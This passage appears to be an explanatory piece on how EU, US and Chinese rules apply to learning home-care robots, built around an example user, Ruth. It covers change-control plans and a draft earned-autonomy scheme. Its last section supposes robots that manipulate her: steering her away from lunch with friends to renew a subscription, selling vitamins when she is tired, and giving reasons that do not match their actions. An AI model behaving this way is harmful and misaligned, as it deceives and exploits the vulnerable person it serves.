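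The main European law for other robots with moving parts will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive remains in force until then. The maker must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and must normally fit an emergency stop. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running and must keep, for five years, a record of each version of its safety software uploaded after sale. These duties matter even for a robot that never learns, because its maker can replace the software remotely.

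The regulation might not apply to Ruth's robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner probably fits this description. It is less clear whether a robot with an arm that handles medicine is a household appliance.

### When the robot changes after approval

Suppose a maker tests Ruth's robot on 3,000 deliveries and it never brings the wrong box. If the deliveries are independent and resemble those in her kitchen, the maker can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000, because a robot with that rate would get through the test only about 5% of the time:

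(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Once the robot learns something, it no longer uses the policy that produced the 3,000 successes, so the maker has to repeat the test or show that what the robot learned could not have affected deliveries. Ordinary use in Ruth's home can't replace the test, because 3,000 deliveries at one tablet a day would take more than eight years.

A one-time certificate does not cover what a machine learns afterwards. Lawmakers can prohibit learning in the functions that protect people, or require someone to assess planned changes in advance.

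The European Union's Machinery Regulation mainly protects the safety functions. The maker must set the limits of these functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If Ruth's daughter taught the robot to hurry, it would be allowed to learn a shorter route to the kitchen, but not to brake later when somebody was in the way. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep to its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must store data on its safety-related decisions for a year, but only for the authorities, so Ruth's daughter would not be entitled under this rule to see the data after an accident.

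The requirement of a defined task is hard to reconcile with a robot that families can teach anything. Routines made of existing skills, such as those in the Teach Me trial, probably meet the requirement, but a grip that the maker never foresaw may not.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they ensure safety functions, which are functions that protect people from a risk. If the robot learned to recognise people lying on the floor so that it could stop in time, that part would need the assessment. A part that learned which tablets to bring probably would not, although the wrong tablet could hurt Ruth more than a bump. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the home, but a maker whose network stopped learning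 at the factory can't be sure whether it counts.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a maker that substantially modifies a high-risk system must show again that it meets the rules. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that continue to learn, where a change does not count as a substantial modification if the maker determined it beforehand and included it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new one. A robot could therefore get better at opening bottles without a new assessment if its maker had planned and documented the improvement, but it would need one if it began to choose Ruth's medicines.

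Under Article 15 of the Act, makers of high-risk systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The learned reminder that moves later each time Ruth follows it is a small example.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply to AI in medical devices and several other regulated products from 2 August 2028. A robot model lawfully on sale before then can stay on sale without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly.

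The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include the one on feedback loops but not Article 43. Regulators will therefore probably keep judging changes to a machine by the Machinery Regulation's own test. Under that test, a modification is substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures.

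Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the move for leaving AI safety functions in machines without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. The criticism is fair for matters such as data quality and bias, but the Machinery Regulation's limits on learning still apply from January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is less critical, arguing that legislators wanted to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, though it accepts that the outcome depends on the content of the Commission's amendment.

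In the United States, a maker of medical devices can get the FDA's approval for future changes along with the device itself. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the version that the agency issued in December 2024, and the current one is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers, though other changes can still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists. If Ruth's robot were a medical device, its maker might fill them in like this:

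- Planned changes: the robot may learn to open new kinds of childproof cap, but it may not choose medicines or grip harder than a set limit.
- Method: the company trains each new version on recorded attempts, tests it on 300 bottles that were not in the training data, and releases it only if it passes.
- Impact assessment: the company checks whether the new version spills tablets or has become worse at carrying cups, and explains how it would withdraw a bad update.

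A plan like this suits updates that the company tests and sends out. It works poorly for a skill that Ruth's daughter teaches the robot, because the company hasn't tested it. The company could limit what such lessons can change, as the Machinery Regulation requires for safety functions, but it can't submit test results for them in advance.

### Levels of Earned Autonomy

The company Wybe Labs has proposed that a learning robot should earn its permissions and be able to lose them. It published a draft, Levels of Earned Autonomy, in August 2026 and invited comments until 30 November. The draft is untested and has no legal force, and Eide and Holt admit that its thresholds don't come from trials. It grades permissions, called grants, instead of robots. Each grant covers one robot, one class of task and one site, so the same robot could be allowed to carry cups unsupervised but need supervision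 to help someone stand.

There are six levels of autonomy. At A0, a person steers the robot. At A1 it assists, at A2 it does a task under supervision, at A3 it works by itself under set conditions, and at A4 it has wider but still limited freedom. A5 would be autonomy without limits, and the draft deliberately offers no way to qualify for it. The way the robot learns and the closeness of its contact with people each set a cap, and the lower cap applies:

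| Job in Ruth's home | Cap from learning | Cap from contact | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings a cup, using a frozen skill | A4 | None | A4 |
| Opens a bottle, using a skill it is still learning there | A3 | None | A3 |
| Opens a bottle, using a skill that a fleet of robots is still learning | A2, unless her site has its own check on updates | None | A2 |
| Helps her out of a chair, using a frozen skill | A4 | A2, with live supervision | A2 |
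| Assists with an injection, using a frozen skill | A4 | A1, with a health worker in charge | A1 |

A robot that receives only tested, versioned updates is capped at A4, the same as a frozen one. This gives makers a reason to collect lessons from homes and release them as updates instead of letting each robot change by itself.

Handling the heart tablet is harder to classify than handling the cup. Carrying a box of tablets to Ruth looks like ordinary interaction, but putting a tablet in her mouth would be a clinical action. Choosing between two boxes involves no closer contact than carrying one, but a wrong choice can do far more harm. A scale based on physical contact therefore leaves out much of the danger in handling medicine.

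Before anyone could apply for a grant for a robot, its AI model would have to pass a safety benchmark, and an independent body would have to score the complete robot on eight abilities, including whether it recognises when it should not act. In an invented example, a care-home robot averages 857 points but gets only a conditional result, because it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. The separate minimum is sensible, since good conversation doesn't make up for poor judgement in an unfamiliar room.

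Every grant starts as provisional. Eide and Holt's example robot delivers meals in a care home at A2, and it can earn A3 if it meets these conditions over a continuous period:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that class of task at that site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour;
- a score of at least 98% for following the required steps when something goes wrong;
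- no unresolved incident as serious as a minor injury or near miss.

Over 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention, which makes the test rather coarse. If interventions come at random, a robot that needs four times as many as permitted still has about a 9% chance of passing, and a robot exactly at the permitted rate has about a 26% chance of failing. A longer test would be fairer but more expensive.

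When something goes wrong, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait for help. If Ruth's robot couldn't open a bottle cap, it would put down the bottle, tell her, back away and message her daughter. This order works well for a stuck cap, but if Ruth has fallen, the robot should not have to move to a safe position before calling for help.

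Suppose the care-home robot earns A3 and a shop then offers the same model to Ruth. Under the rule that care-home evidence doesn't count in a private household, its record can't support a grant in her home. The rule is partly justified, because a care home has staff within call to notice a mistake, whereas Ruth may be alone with a rug, a pan on the stove and two similar boxes of tablets. But it excludes too much evidence. A robot that drops cups in a care home will probably drop them in a kitchen, and thousands of successful stops are at least some evidence that its brakes work. Eide and Holt base the rule on a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which can show what people would accept but not how well a safety record transfers.

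The draft gives no thresholds for private homes. If the care-home figures applied, and fetching the tablet took ten minutes a day, the robot would need more than six and a half years to collect 400 hours, and somebody would have to supervise it during that time. In a care home, the site operator and a named responsible person grant the permission. Ruth's home has no such operator unless she or her daughter takes on the role, and perhaps neither of them could judge the evidence.

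Earned permission lasts only as long as the robot's record stays good enough, which deals with the problem of the one-time certificate. A near miss or minor injury suspends the permission and automatically lowers the robot by one level. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. For Ruth, though, a drop from A3 to A2 means the robot needs supervision again, and if nobody can come, she loses its help that morning.

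### Companionship, emotion and manipulation

A robot could have a perfect record under this scheme while choosing its actions to get a subscription renewed. No known standard certifies that a robot acts out of concern. The closest may be IEEE 7014, published in 2024, which gives ethical guidance for systems that emulate empathy by detecting or simulating emotions. It doesn't cover whether a robot chooses its actions for Ruth's welfare.

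The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", including through gestures and facial expressions, and to tell their operators what they are going to do and why. Makers must also reduce psychological stress. The renewal robot could meet these requirements, since it is polite, relaxing company and can always give a reason for suggesting a film. Eide and Holt's assessment comes closer to testing the robot's aim, because it includes whether the reasons a robot gives match what it does. A robot that tells Ruth to stay in because of the cold, but gives the same advice on warm days, would do badly.

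Some laws on AI companions and manipulation apply to robots as well as chatbots. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age or disability, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could plausibly cover the vitamin seller's robot, because it waits until Ruth is tired. But a few unnecessary vitamins may not amount to significant harm. Talking her out of one lunch with her friends would not either, but keeping her from them for a year might.

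Under the European Union's Omnibus, only a short list of the AI Act's articles still applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the ban on manipulation isn't on it. The ban should still cover a robot's conversation if a separate program handles collision avoidance. But if one network does both and counts as high-risk, a literal reading could exempt it from the ban, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

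The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, organisations have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and when it uses emotion recognition. Ruth can see that her robot is a machine, but she may not know that it is examining her face for signs of sadness. The Act also lists emotion recognition from faces or voices as a high-risk use, and the main duties for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027. A robot that tries to notice when Ruth is upset can therefore face stricter rules than one that ignores her mood. This is reasonable, because the vitamin seller would also find that information useful.

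In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, while California requires operators to disclose this if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking otherwise. California's definition covers systems that use natural language, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It doesn't require a screen, so it could cover a talking robot such as ElliQ, but not Paro, which doesn't use language. The definition also excludes simple voice-controlled speakers that don't build a relationship.

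China's internet regulator went further on dependence in its December 2025 draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would forbid services designed to replace social contact or make users dependent. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibit imitating an older user's relatives. The wording is broad enough to cover the software in a talking robot. It is unclear whether the ban on imitating relatives would apply to an invented one, such as the grandchild played by the Hyodol doll.

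The renewal robot could comply with both American laws. It could remind Ruth that it isn't human, give her a crisis line number if she spoke of suicide, and still suggest the film instead of lunch. The Chinese draft would be a bigger obstacle, because it covers the maker's design goals. An inspector would still need evidence of those goals, such as the score the company used in training or its tests of what the robot does when a user is about to go out.
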